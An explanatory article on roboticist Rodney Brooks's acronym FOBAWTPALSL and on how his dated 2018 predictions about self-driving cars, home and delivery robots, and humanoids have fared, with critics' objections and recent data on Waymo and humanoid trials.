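# FOBAWTPALSL: Rodney Brooks on the fear of looking like a techno-pessimist, and how his own predictions fared

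## What does FOBAWTPALSL mean, and where did it come from?

FOBAWTPALSL stands for "Fear Of Being A Wimpy Techno-Pessimist And Looking Stupid Later". The roboticist Rodney Brooks coined the acronym in late 2023 to name the social pressure not to voice doubts about a new technology. People who do may look timid now, and foolish in a few years if the technology succeeds. Brooks (2025) holds that this fear, together with FOMO (fear of missing out), leads people to expect new technology too early. On 1 January 2018 he published his own dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and artificial intelligence (AI), and human spaceflight, and he has posted a scorecard on them every January since.

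Brooks joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984. He directed its AI Lab from 1997 to 2003 and then the new Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 2007, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who has summarised several years of his arguments. He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI, whose machines move goods around warehouses and factories. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) contrasts the Robust.AI machines with driverless taxis that depend on remote staff, saying of his own product, "They just work." He makes his living from robots that have human partners, and this commercial interest is a reason for some caution about his argument that robots without them are a long way off. His business is also the source of his expertise, since one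 of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes and he has seen how they fare there.

### The talk at MIT

Brooks says only that he coined the acronym for a talk at MIT on generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces new text or images resembling the material it learned from. Judging by the date, place and subject, the talk was very probably his keynote of 28 November 2023, which opened a symposium called "Generative AI: Shaping the Future". However, MIT News' report on the keynote, *What does the future hold for generative AI?*, does not mention the acronym, and MIT held four other symposia on generative AI that week.

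The content of the keynote fits the acronym, though, because the acronym names a motive for the kind of stampede Brooks described. MIT News reports that he was not much worried about models that might one day surpass human intelligence. He worried about researchers throwing away decades of good work, close to a breakthrough, to chase the latest thing, about venture capital firms swarming blindly towards the highest margins, and about a generation of engineers who might forget that other kinds of software exist. He also told the audience that people who expect generative AI to solve the world's problems and people who expect it only to create new ones both overestimate it.

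### The argument of the rant

Brooks described the idea on his blog on 1 January 2025, in a passage he labelled a rant near the top of his seventh annual scorecard. He writes that FOMO and FOBAWTPALSL are two insecurities that produce "herd-like behavior" on almost any topic, as people rush to put money, effort or hope into marginal ideas once they become a little popular. His example from outside research is the scare over foreign drones in American skies, which he thinks had much in common with the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, is close.

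FOMO draws people in, because an investor who sees others getting rich wants a share. FOBAWTPALSL keeps quiet the doubters who might have slowed the others down. Brooks describes three ways the resulting hype does damage. Venture capitalists prefer an untested idea with an enormous possible payoff to a tested one that would make a sound, ordinary business. Young researchers work on the fashionable topic because they do not want to look old-fashioned. Students choose degrees based on a distorted picture of which careers have a future. The young researchers come closest to a pure case of FOBAWTPALSL, because they fear their colleagues' opinion and have no fortune at stake.

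The rant then turns to forecasts. Brooks grants that AI has made significant progress over the past decade and that people across science and technology now use the new tools. But he denies that the world is on the verge of eliminating white-collar or blue-collar jobs, ending coding as a job, replacing drivers worldwide, or replacing scientists with programs. He says humanoid robots will not take jobs for decades. He blames the shorter timetables on FOBAWTPALSL, which he says drives the "technology and prognosticator class". He made these denials in January 2025, and his tone about the technology has since warmed somewhat. In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, an essay of 8 November, Brooks (2026) credits current machine learning with "tremendous success after success" but insists that nobody knows how far the present methods will go.

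Three separate claims are packed into this argument, and they need different kinds of evidence:

- People feel the fear. This is a claim about psychology, and the evidence for it would have to come from what people think and say, in private as well as in public.
- The fear makes them follow the crowd. This is a claim about causes, and it has an obvious rival: people may crowd into a technology because they have all seen the same impressive demonstration and drawn the same conclusion from it.
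- The forecasts that result are too early. Anyone with a calendar can check this one, provided that the forecasts carry dates.

Brooks's argument that following the crowd leads people to forecast too early also assumes, without saying so, that the fashionable opinion is optimistic, as he plainly believes it is for AI. In a profession where everyone sneers at a new technology, the fear of looking stupid would hold back the enthusiasts, and forecasts would come out too late. A scorecard of dated predictions can provide evidence only about whether forecasts run early, not about whether Brooks has explained the cause correctly.

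### Watson and the radiologists

Brooks uses medicine to show that he has seen all this before. In February 2011, IBM's computer program Watson beat the best human players at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He quotes a *New York Times* story by John Markoff from the following day, in which IBM executives said they would work with Columbia University and the University of Maryland on an assistant with voice recognition that doctors could consult, perhaps within 18 months. A Columbia professor of clinical medicine who was working with IBM expected such tools to change what medical schools ask of their students. Doctors and health executives whom Brooks had never met began asking him about the future of medicine, and he told them it would stay much as it was.

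Brooks was right that doctors did not become obsolete. But the story he quotes promised only a machine that doctors could ask questions. The fear of obsolescence seems to have come from the people who approached him. The checkable part of IBM's announcement is its 18-month timeline, and Brooks does not report whether the company met it.

His other medical case is a prediction with a specific deadline. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples), said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, by 2021. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that this still had not happened. "We need more radiologists than ever," he wrote. He added that radiologists do use deep learning to catch things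 they would otherwise miss, but they also reason about what might have caused an anomaly. Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, a 2025 interview with Brooks, describes the same division of labour, in which software picks out possible problems in a medical image and a doctor makes the diagnosis.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad. If Brooks is right about demand, a health service that had followed it in 2016 would have been badly short of radiologists by 2025. A shortage does not settle Hinton's forecast, however, because software could beat radiologists at reading a given type of scan while they remained in demand. Their work includes more than reading scans, and hospitals may order more scans as reading them gets easier. Brooks offers no figures on accuracy. The case best supports his broader point that a tool can be very good at a task without eliminating the profession that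 performs it.

FOBAWTPALSL is harder to find in either story. IBM had a product to sell. Hinton had spent a career on neural networks and had every reason to believe in them, and "completely obvious" does not suggest he was hiding doubts. If the fear played a part, it would have influenced the hospital managers, journalists and investors who heard these claims and did not challenge them, but Brooks does not give their side.

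### A mouthful

Brooks suspected from the start that the acronym was "a little bit too much of a mouthful to catch on", and he seems to have been right. The clearest example of someone else using it is the Newsweek interview, in which Marcus Weldon treats FOBAWTPALSL as central to Brooks's analysis and explains it as pressure to embrace AI uncritically for fear of having missed a revolution. Brooks says in the interview that nobody wants to be the one who saw the new thing and "pooh-poohed it", so people do not examine the claims carefully enough. He compares the result to five-year-olds playing soccer, who all run to the ball. In his view, this harms the many other lines of research that were "getting close to something good" when everybody left.

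Still, Newsweek got the word from Brooks, so the interview is weak evidence that other people use it independently of him. Wladawsky-Berger summarised the January 2025 scorecard at length within the month but left out the acronym. Brooks didn't use it either when he reviewed all of his 2018 predictions in July 2026.

### The predictions of 2018 and how to read them

Those predictions are almost six years older than the acronym. In the post that introduced them, *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) offered a plainer explanation for premature forecasts, observing that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it works. He called himself a "techno-realist" and was already rejecting the label "techno-pessimist", which he later built into the acronym.

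Brooks dated his predictions and invited people to hold him to them. Physicists, entrepreneurs and academics were making wild predictions about AI and faced no consequences for being wrong, and he admitted that the same was true of his own skepticism. His dates covered the next 32 years, up to 1 January 2050, just after his 95th birthday. In his 2023 scorecard, he added that he had wanted to slow down a public that feared truck driving jobs would soon disappear and hoped Mars would soon offer a refuge. A year later, Brooks (2024) named a more specific target, a collection of 2017 forecasts in which car makers and their suppliers said when they would have self-driving cars. He had believed none of the dates.

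In 2018 Brooks used a rough method that judged how soon a technology would arrive by how far it had already been developed. If nobody had demonstrated it even in a laboratory, he put it a long, long way off, even if physics allowed it. If only prototypes existed, it was still a long way off. If versions were already in use at scale and only needed gradual improvement, it might come fairly soon, unless customers didn't want it. Electric cars and reusable rockets counted as "easy" because engineers could draw on decades of work on cars and rockets. Brooks acknowledged that his rules could fail. They would have predicted universal use by about 2010 of IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, which engineers had defined by 1996, but most internet traffic still ran on the old system at the end of 2017.

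Each prediction carries one or more of three labels. NET means "no earlier than". Brooks gave "dexterous robot hands generally available" the label NET 2030, so the prediction is wrong if they become generally available before 2030. BY means by the end of the stated year. He gave the label BY 2018 to the next time a private company would launch people on a sub-orbital flight, one that reaches space without circling the Earth, and Virgin Galactic did so on 13 December 2018. NIML means "not in my lifetime", which Brooks defines as not before 2050. He gave this label to a regular Hyperloop service between two cities, which would carry passengers in capsules through long sealed tubes. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which together set a window. For example, Brooks also labelled the robot hands BY 2040, with the comment "I hope!"

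A year later, Brooks (2019) began scoring his predictions in *Predictions Scorecard*, colouring a date green if he had been accurate, red if he had been too pessimistic and blue if he had been too optimistic. A NET date turns green as soon as its year arrives without the event, and it cannot turn red if the event comes decades late or never happens. Brooks saw this problem and reserved a paler blue that he might use for NET dates that had turned green long ago when the event still had not happened. A green NET date is therefore good evidence against anyone who had promised the event sooner, but much weaker evidence that Brooks knew when it would happen. Only one of the eighteen predictions in his original table on cars has a BY date.

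## How did his predictions about self-driving cars fare, and does he mark them fairly?

The industry executives' forecasts that provoked Brooks's car predictions date from March 2017, according to Brooks (2023), who has reprinted a chart of them many times since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts twenty forecasts, eighteen of which had fallen due by the end of 2025, some as much as seven years earlier. He writes that none of the eighteen came true on time and none has come true since. His total has varied slightly, since in January 2024 he counted seventeen failures and six forecasts still to come, which makes twenty-three, but his count of successes stayed at zero throughout.

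Whether a forecast counts as correct depends heavily on the definition of "self-driving", as Jaguar Land Rover's shows. The company had expected fully autonomous cars by 2024. Brooks marked that forecast wrong in January 2025, after months of sharing San Francisco's streets with driverless Jaguars. The cars belonged to Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, which had added sensors and software to vehicles Jaguar built. Brooks did not accept that they drove themselves.

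By Brooks's count, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted eleven years in a row that full self-driving would arrive the following year. Musk also promised a million robotaxis by 2020, and Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, put the actual number at "solidly zero". Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025, with thirty cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. In October Musk said the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, and by November he was talking about doubling the fleet.

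### The predictions and what became of them

Brooks's own dates were mostly much later. In July 2026 he reviewed the whole list and scored three car predictions early, because he thought they could no longer fail. The main predictions stood as follows in late 2026.

| Prediction | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2021 | Cruise was charging for night-time rides in San Francisco by January 2023; Brooks later denied that they were driverless |
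| Such a service in 10 major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | NET 2025 | Has not happened |
| Such a service in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo operates in about 15, without the shared use of cars |
| A driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, in part of one major city | NET 2032 | In dispute |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | Brooks knew of no city with plans for a ban |
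| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Any US resident with enough money can buy a flying car | NET 2036 | Has not happened, on Brooks's definition |

The restricted taxi service arrived close to the earliest date Brooks had given. In May 2022 he took three rides in one evening with Cruise, which General Motors owned, and called the service "truly driverless". It ran only on nights with good weather, from about 10:30pm to 5am, much like the limited start he had predicted. A year later he withdrew the description, because Cruise had admitted that remote staff intervened a few percent of the time. His prediction of NET 2021 (no earlier than 2021) is correct whether the service came in 2022 or never came. But without the retraction, a first paid service within two years of his earliest date would have been the best evidence in the car table that he could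 judge timing as well as other people's exaggeration.

In 2023 one of Cruise's self-driving cars struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged the person about 20 feet while trying to pull off the road. General Motors suspended the service and closed it for good in December 2024, after spending $10 billion over nearly a decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (2024) treated the authorities' action against robotaxis as having "ultimately validated" the skeptics.

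That judgement has held up poorly, because Waymo kept expanding. According to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), it gave 4 million rides in 2024 and 15 million in 2025, and grew from five US cities at the end of 2025 to 14 at the start of September 2026. 商傳媒's *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on Fortune, put the number at 15 by the end of October. Some of these services began with a limited group of users, but Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that anyone with the app could now hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Two weeks later, Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) reported a further expansion in five cities, including Los Angeles and Nashville.

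Waymo says little about the size of its fleet. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The city figures add up to at least 3,600 cars, roughly double the estimate Brooks quotes for August 2025.

Waymo has grown somewhat faster than Brooks expected. In July 2026 he assumed that it would double from five cities to ten during the year, and he argued that it could not then quintuple to fifty in 2027. It has instead tripled to fifteen, so it needs to grow a little more than threefold to reach fifty. Adding thirty-five cities in a year is still much harder than adding ten. Counting by municipality would help Waymo somewhat, because its San Francisco service area extends to San Jose, one of the biggest US cities. Waymo remains very unlikely to reach fifty before 2028, so Brooks will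 probably be right, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

### Is a Waymo driverless?

Brooks's most important prediction here was that a driverless taxi that picks people up and drops them off where they like would arrive no earlier than 2032. He commented at the time that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do this. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He still did not concede the point, objecting that humans help the cars and that a Waymo decides where to stop, sometimes half a block from his house in the rain.

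Brooks created a new mark, "hemming and hawing", for predictions about something that seems to have happened but where companies have not delivered what they promised. In July 2026 he gave Waymo as his leading example and said of such predictions, "I do want to claim accuracy". He identified three groups of people who support the cars. Customer agents talk to passengers through a system in the car, and remote staff give the car instructions. Gig workers, who find the jobs on an app called Honk, are paid about $20 each time they close a door that a passenger has left open.

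The dispute is mainly about the remote staff. When a car cannot interpret its surroundings, it sends a request for help. A person looks at the images from its cameras and gives an instruction such as "go around this truck". That person has no steering wheel or pedals, and the car works out the steering and braking itself. Brooks thinks he watched this happen in November 2025, when a Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a lorry unloading outside his house. He walked towards the car to make it back away. After a long pause it turned round and left, and he inferred that somebody had finally told it to.

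Waymo itself described the system after a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when its cars blocked junctions across the city. In a statement Brooks quotes, the company said its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but "may occasionally request a confirmation check". They passed more than 7,000 dead lights that Saturday, and the requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, so the cars waited. Waymo said it would update the software so that cars could act more decisively in a power cut. To Brooks, the confirmation checks looked like a safety feature from early testing that Waymo should have outgrown before it put so many cars on the road.

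In January 2025 Brooks wrote that the cars needed remote human help once every one to two miles, citing only unnamed "reports". A year later he put the figure at "every few miles". His critics tended to cite a different statistic. California makes companies report disengagements, in which a car under test drops out of autonomous mode and a human takes over the driving. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a thread that calvinfo started on the technology forum Hacker News, a user called bhelkey pointed out that Waymo had driven about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024, which seems to suggest that its cars rarely rely on people. Another user, strange_quark, who claimed to have worked on such systems, replied that remote help does not count as a disengagement and that companies closely guard their figures for it. Bhelkey accepted the correction.

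*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses newer and better data from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxis. Between July and September 2026, Waymo's cars in the state stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles. That is about one stop every 200 miles, or four per hundred rides. This rate is some fifty times the one implied by bhelkey's disengagement figure, but at most a hundredth of the one implied by Brooks's January 2025 figure, which would mean roughly 17 to 33 million requests in the quarter.

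Hubbard's figure is for stops, so it may leave out cars that get human advice before they have to brake, and the true rate of advice could be higher. Still, a hundredfold gap is a lot to explain by help that nobody notices, and Brooks has never given a source that would explain it. The cars may also have improved between his estimate and these data.

### The goalposts

Brooks's refusal to count Waymo annoyed many readers. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), the Hacker News thread on that year's scorecard, the user coderintherye accused him of changing his criteria whenever a prediction failed. Another user, sashank_1509, doubted that Waymo could ever satisfy him, arguing that even if it needed help only once in 1,000 miles, Brooks could multiply that rate by all the miles Americans drive and announce billions of interventions a year.

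The pseudonymous writer Gwern was harsher, calling Brooks's criticisms of Waymo "absurd to the point of dishonesty". Brooks had complained about cars that waited too long behind a truck, honked at each other in a car park, or were attacked by vandals, and Gwern thought these complaints trivial compared with millions of miles of driving. Gwern also accused Brooks of discussing Tesla to avoid Waymo, arguing that only the best self-driving car matters to whether self-driving cars exist. Gwern said that a rock with "nothing in AI ever works" written on it could replace the scorecards.

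The charge about Tesla is unfair, because Brooks's scorecard has a long section on Waymo, where he says that he mostly feels safe in the cars and that they take their turn at junctions "pretty well". But Gwern is right about the best car, and Brooks seems to agree, since he too thinks Waymo's success or failure will settle the matter. The joke about the rock also has some merit, because if no driverless taxi service has ever existed, as Brooks insists, then the rock has so far done as well as he has on every taxi prediction.

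Other users sided with Brooks. mvdtnz thought a car was plainly not self-driving if humans were operating it, and strange_quark answered the accusation of legalism by saying that the companies were the ones "doing the lawyering". Brooks argues that in 2018 "self-driving" implied at least level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, where no human has to take over as long as the car stays in a set area and the weather is suitable. He says a car that calls for help does less than that, even if a passenger cannot tell the difference.

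Brooks can claim some consistency. In January 2024, a year before he granted that Waymo's service looked like his NET 2032 item, he wrote that human intervention meant Cruise was not driverless, and that people should assume the same of Waymo unless it clearly stated otherwise. He remarked then that the NET 2032 service had looked close "until the dirty laundry came out", so the objection already supported his prediction for that date. But he applied it equally to his NET 2021 prediction, which it did not help.

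In July 2026, Brooks agreed to count "Waymo style services where a remote human operator can intervene" for his prediction about fifty cities, since the world had "changed out from under" him. This didn't change the result, because Waymo was nowhere near fifty cities. But he didn't make the same concession for the NET 2032 prediction, which he would then have had to mark wrong. That prediction requires only part of one city, and its 2018 wording does not mention remote help. On an ordinary reading of "driverless taxi", a car with nobody at the wheel qualifies even if it stops for advice on four rides in a hundred. Brooks was too pessimistic about this one, by roughly the eight years he himself named.

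His strictness is easier to defend for flying cars, the other example he gives of hemming and hawing. In 2018 he used the term to mean a vehicle that can both drive on roads and fly. Companies have since used it for electric helicopters with many rotors and no wheels, which can't drive at all. Even these have made little progress. Analysts had forecast $1.5 billion in worldwide revenue from electric air taxis in 2025, and Brooks puts the actual figure at zero. One company he had been following went into receivership, and another went into bankruptcy twice.

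In January 2026, a Hacker News user thought the NET 2036 prediction was about to be proved wrong because the Californian firm Alef had started making a flying car. Others replied that nobody had seen a video of it changing from car to aircraft, and that Alef planned to certify it for only about 25 mph on public roads. A narrow definition of a flying car excludes a product that barely works, whereas Waymo was giving about 51,000 rides a day in California by September 2026.

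### A date that cannot come too early

Electric cars show the weakness of Brooks's marking more clearly than taxis do, because nobody disputes the definition. He predicted that fully battery-powered cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. People told him in 2018 that this was much too pessimistic. The share was 5.3% at the start of 2022 and peaked at 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers rushed to use a federal tax credit before it expired. For 2025 as a whole it was under 8.5%. In July 2026 Brooks called his 2027 forecast "a solid prediction" and, immediately afterwards, "probably wildly optimistic".

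Both descriptions are accurate. Brooks said electric cars would not reach 30% before 2027, and they will not. But anyone who took 2027 as a guide to when they would reach it would have been badly misled. In January 2025 he reckoned that their share needed two more doublings and was doubling every four or five years, which would put 30% in the early to middle 2030s. An earlier NET date is always safer but less informative, because it rules out fewer years. Suppose two other people had made the same prediction in 2018, one with the date NET 2020 and the other with NET 2035. In January 2027 the first will be as right as Brooks. The second is also right so far, and had a much more accurate view of the car market.

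A commenter called rexreed made the same complaint in the 2025 thread. Press coverage could also make the results sound more impressive than they were. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* quotes a January 2023 column that credited him with 14 accurate predictions across all his subjects, some of them accurate only because nothing had happened yet.

Brooks expects his one car prediction with a BY date, the ban on human drivers in part of a city, to fail. He said in July 2026 that no city, except perhaps Singapore, had given the idea any thought, and that his hope for the early 2030s was "in grave danger". One case proves little, but like his record on electric cars, it suggests that Brooks too can be over-optimistic when he predicts that something will happen by a certain date, rather than that it won't happen before then.

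He also gives no probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether he was nearly certain of NET 2027 or thought it slightly more likely than not, which makes it hard to know how much credit he deserves. If he had called ten predictions "90% likely", readers could check whether about nine came true. He also decides for himself whether an event has occurred. Several commenters wanted him to use a public forecasting site such as Metaculus, where somebody else would decide. An outside judge would have mattered a great deal for his Waymo predictions, though not at all for those about electric cars. In his favour, he leaves the original wording and dates in place and readily admits when he has been too optimistic, so his critics could build their case almost entirely from what he published.

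Denzel, another commenter in the 2025 thread, gave the best defence of the NET dates, which is that they were a "counter-prediction" to the executives promising driverless cars within a few years. Saying "not before 2032" in reply to those promises was neither timid nor obvious. Brooks has described his purpose in the same way. An executive who says "by 2021" and a skeptic who says "no earlier than 2032" cannot both be right, and the skeptic is right whether the true date is 2033 or 2060.

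Judged as replies to the executives' forecasts, Brooks's car predictions did very well. The eighteen failed forecasts are not independent confirmations, because the executives were all relying on the same technology at the same time and could easily all be wrong together. Still, they had the most information and the most money at stake, and Brooks said publicly that they would miss their deadlines before most of those deadlines arrived. But the one time an event seemed about to happen earlier than he had predicted, he ended up arguing about the word "driverless".

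### Waymo, Zoox and the money

In the spring of 2025, Brooks tried a different kind of forecast in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, setting no date except the end of the period, 1 January 2036. He predicted that Waymo and Amazon's company Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States or the industry abandons them there, and wrote that "no one else matters." He expects the rate of human intervention to be the key measure, because it will determine whether the services make a profit.

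Zoox, whose cars have no steering wheel, is a long way behind Waymo. In July 2026 Brooks described its San Francisco service as still not really open to the public. Waymo is therefore the main test. In January 2025 Brooks gave it two years to expand fast enough, and come close enough to profit, to justify raising the enormous sums a national service would need. Otherwise, he thought, large-scale use of cars with remote helpers would not happen for another decade or two.

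With a month of the two years left, Waymo has expanded and has raised the money. 商傳媒 reports that it raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed $5 billion in October. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. That loss was up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, though not all of it is Waymo's, because the division includes other ventures.

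It is less clear that human helpers are what keeps Waymo from making a profit. One commenter in the 2025 thread, kqr, observed that factories gained from automation long before they could do without operators, because one person could now run eight machines. Another, in 2026, put the price of a Waymo Jaguar at over $150,000 and guessed that the cars and their upkeep cost more than the people who assist them. Hubbard's analysis gives Brooks some support. The rate of remote assistance stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles for two consecutive quarters, so the staff's work grew in proportion to the miles driven. But 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California that summer were without a passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before, and Waymo has to pay for those miles no matter how rarely the cars need help.

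## How did his predictions about robots, AI and spaceflight fare?

Brooks knows robots better than he knows cars. His research group at MIT began building a humanoid in 1992, and between 2012 and 2018 Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of factory robots with human-like upper bodies. In 2018 he made dated predictions about four things that people do easily and robots did badly: finding their way around a home, carrying a parcel to the door, helping an old person wash or get out of bed, and using their hands. None of those predictions has failed, but by late 2026 engineers had come closer to solving home navigation and parcel delivery than he was willing to grant.

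### Around the house

Brooks predicted when a robot would be able to get around "just about any US home", with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In January 2026 he wrote that nobody had demonstrated such a robot. He did not count Amazon's Astro or Matic's robot vacuum, which navigate well but cannot climb a step. He also excluded small four-legged robots, which flail their legs to stay up, are unsafe around children and can do nothing useful once they arrive. In July he dismissed the humanoid videos as theatre, saying the "homes" in them were film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody in the way.

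Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) presents a robot that attempted cleaning tasks in homes that were not in its training data. In its announcement *Project Go-Big*, Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, claimed that its robot could cross "complex, cluttered home environments" on a spoken command such as "Go water the plants". Neither company had shown a robot that could handle both steps and clutter.

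Better evidence came on 17 September 2026, when Figure published a test of Helix 2.5, the neural network that controls its robots, in 30 homes it had rented around San Francisco. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a Chinese news report, describes the rules. The robots had to put away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed, or fold a towel and drop it in a basket. Figure had collected no data in any of the homes. Half-finished tasks earned no credit, and a robot failed if a person stepped in even once for safety. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

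Figure ran this test itself and had already trained the robots on the same three chores elsewhere. Even so, its comparison is awkward for Brooks. A second model, identical except that Figure had not first trained it on a large collection of human behaviour, succeeded only 9% of the time. Brooks had written in January that humanoid companies were collecting the wrong data and that he was confident of this for the next ten years. He was talking about dexterity, and putting toys in a basket takes little of it, but the data on human behaviour clearly helped the robots cope with an unfamiliar house.

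Other groups showed different parts of the skill in the same few months. *TANGO* (Shah, 2026) describes a network that moves a humanoid's arms and torso out of the way as it walks through a cluttered room. Shah trained the network entirely in simulation, and it worked on a real Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT Astra to control the same type of robot in a kitchen it had never seen. It gathered coffee bags, threw out cartons that had gone off, and found medicine that was out of view by consulting images it had stored. According to the caption of a Xinhua video, *Humanoid robot navigates complex terrain on the fly* (2026), another Chinese humanoid, the AGIBOT A3 Ultra, climbs stairs and squeezes sideways through gaps.

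None of these demonstrations covers "just about any US home". But a laboratory demonstration is a modest requirement, and together these robots have handled clutter, strangers' houses and stairs. Brooks said in July that there had been no demonstration, but that was probably out of date by November. This reflects well on his original prediction, because the demonstration seems to be arriving in the first year he allowed.

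In January 2025 Brooks gave a rule that a robot needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and ten more years for each additional nine. A robot that fails 44% of its chores is far from that reliability. By this rule a dependable product would arrive in 2036 or later, well after the 2030 he gave as the earliest date.

*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robotics company 1X is already taking orders for its NEO home robot at $20,000, with US deliveries due to start in 2026. The robot will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise harder jobs. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) covers a San Francisco company that offers house cleaning by humanoids. If such robots become popular while still relying on remote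 human help, Brooks will face the Waymo argument again.

### Parcels, old people and hands

Brooks predicted that a delivery robot able to carry a package from a vehicle into a house and set it down inside the front door would be demonstrated no earlier than 2025 and deployed no earlier than 2028. In January 2026 he wrote that nobody had demonstrated such a robot, and that he no longer expected to see one deployed this decade.

 

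In July Brooks marked the 2028 date as safe and still saw no "plausible demos". He pointed out that small food delivery robots need at least three people per delivery: one to load the food, one to take it out and one to watch from a distance.

Brooks's claim that nobody had shown anything plausible was too sweeping. Boston Dynamics had posted a video at least ten days before he wrote that. Popa (2026), in *Boston Dynamics is testing Spot as a package delivery robot*, describes how a driver loads parcels onto a conveyor belt on the back of Spot, the company's four-legged robot. Spot then walks to the house and runs the belt to set the parcel down. Brooks had argued in January that a four-legged robot might manage the stairs but could not handle the package, and the belt gets around that objection. TechRadar's *Evri tests the UK’s first two-legged delivery robots* covers a British courier firm's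 trial of a machine that steps out of vans and climbs stairs with parcels of up to 15kg. Neither robot fulfils the prediction, since Spot stops at the doorstep and needs a human to load it, and Evri presents its robot as support for couriers.

His forecast for care of the elderly is better supported. He predicted that no robot would give physical help with several tasks, such as washing and using the toilet, before 2028. In July 2026 he scored this early as correct, because he knew of no robot that could do even one of these tasks repeatedly. In 2018 he had hoped that governments would foresee the shortage of carers and pay for the basic research, but he says they did not. Makers of humanoids have moved towards lighter robots, which do less damage when they fall over but cannot hold up a person who is falling. Salvador cites a 2025 review of 41 studies of care robots that found benefits for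 depression and quality of life, which is encouraging but has little bearing on whether robots can give physical help.

Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040. In January 2026 he saw real progress in suction grippers, which can now pick items from a jumbled pile, but very little in hands with fingers. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes hands with cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips. This partly addresses his complaint that companies train robots as if forces didn't matter, but better sensors in one company's robot don't make dexterous hands generally available.

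### Humanoids at work

In the spring of 2025 Brooks also made two predictions about humanoid robots up to the start of 2036. He said their dexterity in actual use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands", and that walking humanoids would stay too dangerous for people to be near unless engineers invented new kinds of mechanical systems.

In his first review, in January 2026, Brooks complained that the robots had demonstrated no practical work. By BMW's account, he was wrong. Salvador reports that a Figure robot spent ten months of 2025 at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where it placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or a little over one a minute. BMW also added safety barriers and partitions, which fits his prediction about danger fairly well.

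Paid work of this kind is still rare. Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records in the field, took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an article on an investment site. Investors valued the company at $2.5 billion when it went public in November. The same article quotes an estimate by the founder of LinkerBot, another robotics company, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. By the same estimate, only a few thousand are working, and people bought most of the rest for entertainment. Factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots that year.

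Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports a larger planned order, with the robots going into warehouses over four years if trials succeed. In January 2026 Brooks cited a chief executive who expected humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030. Brooks objected that no technology has ever spread that fast, and he is surely right that this forecast will fail.

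His predictions for 2036 will be harder to score, because "pathetic" is not a measurable standard and his prediction about safety would no longer apply to robots with a new mechanical design. He also expects companies to give their robots wheels and simple grippers and still call them humanoids. If they do, he and his critics could disagree about what counts as a humanoid.

### Was ChatGPT the "next big thing"?

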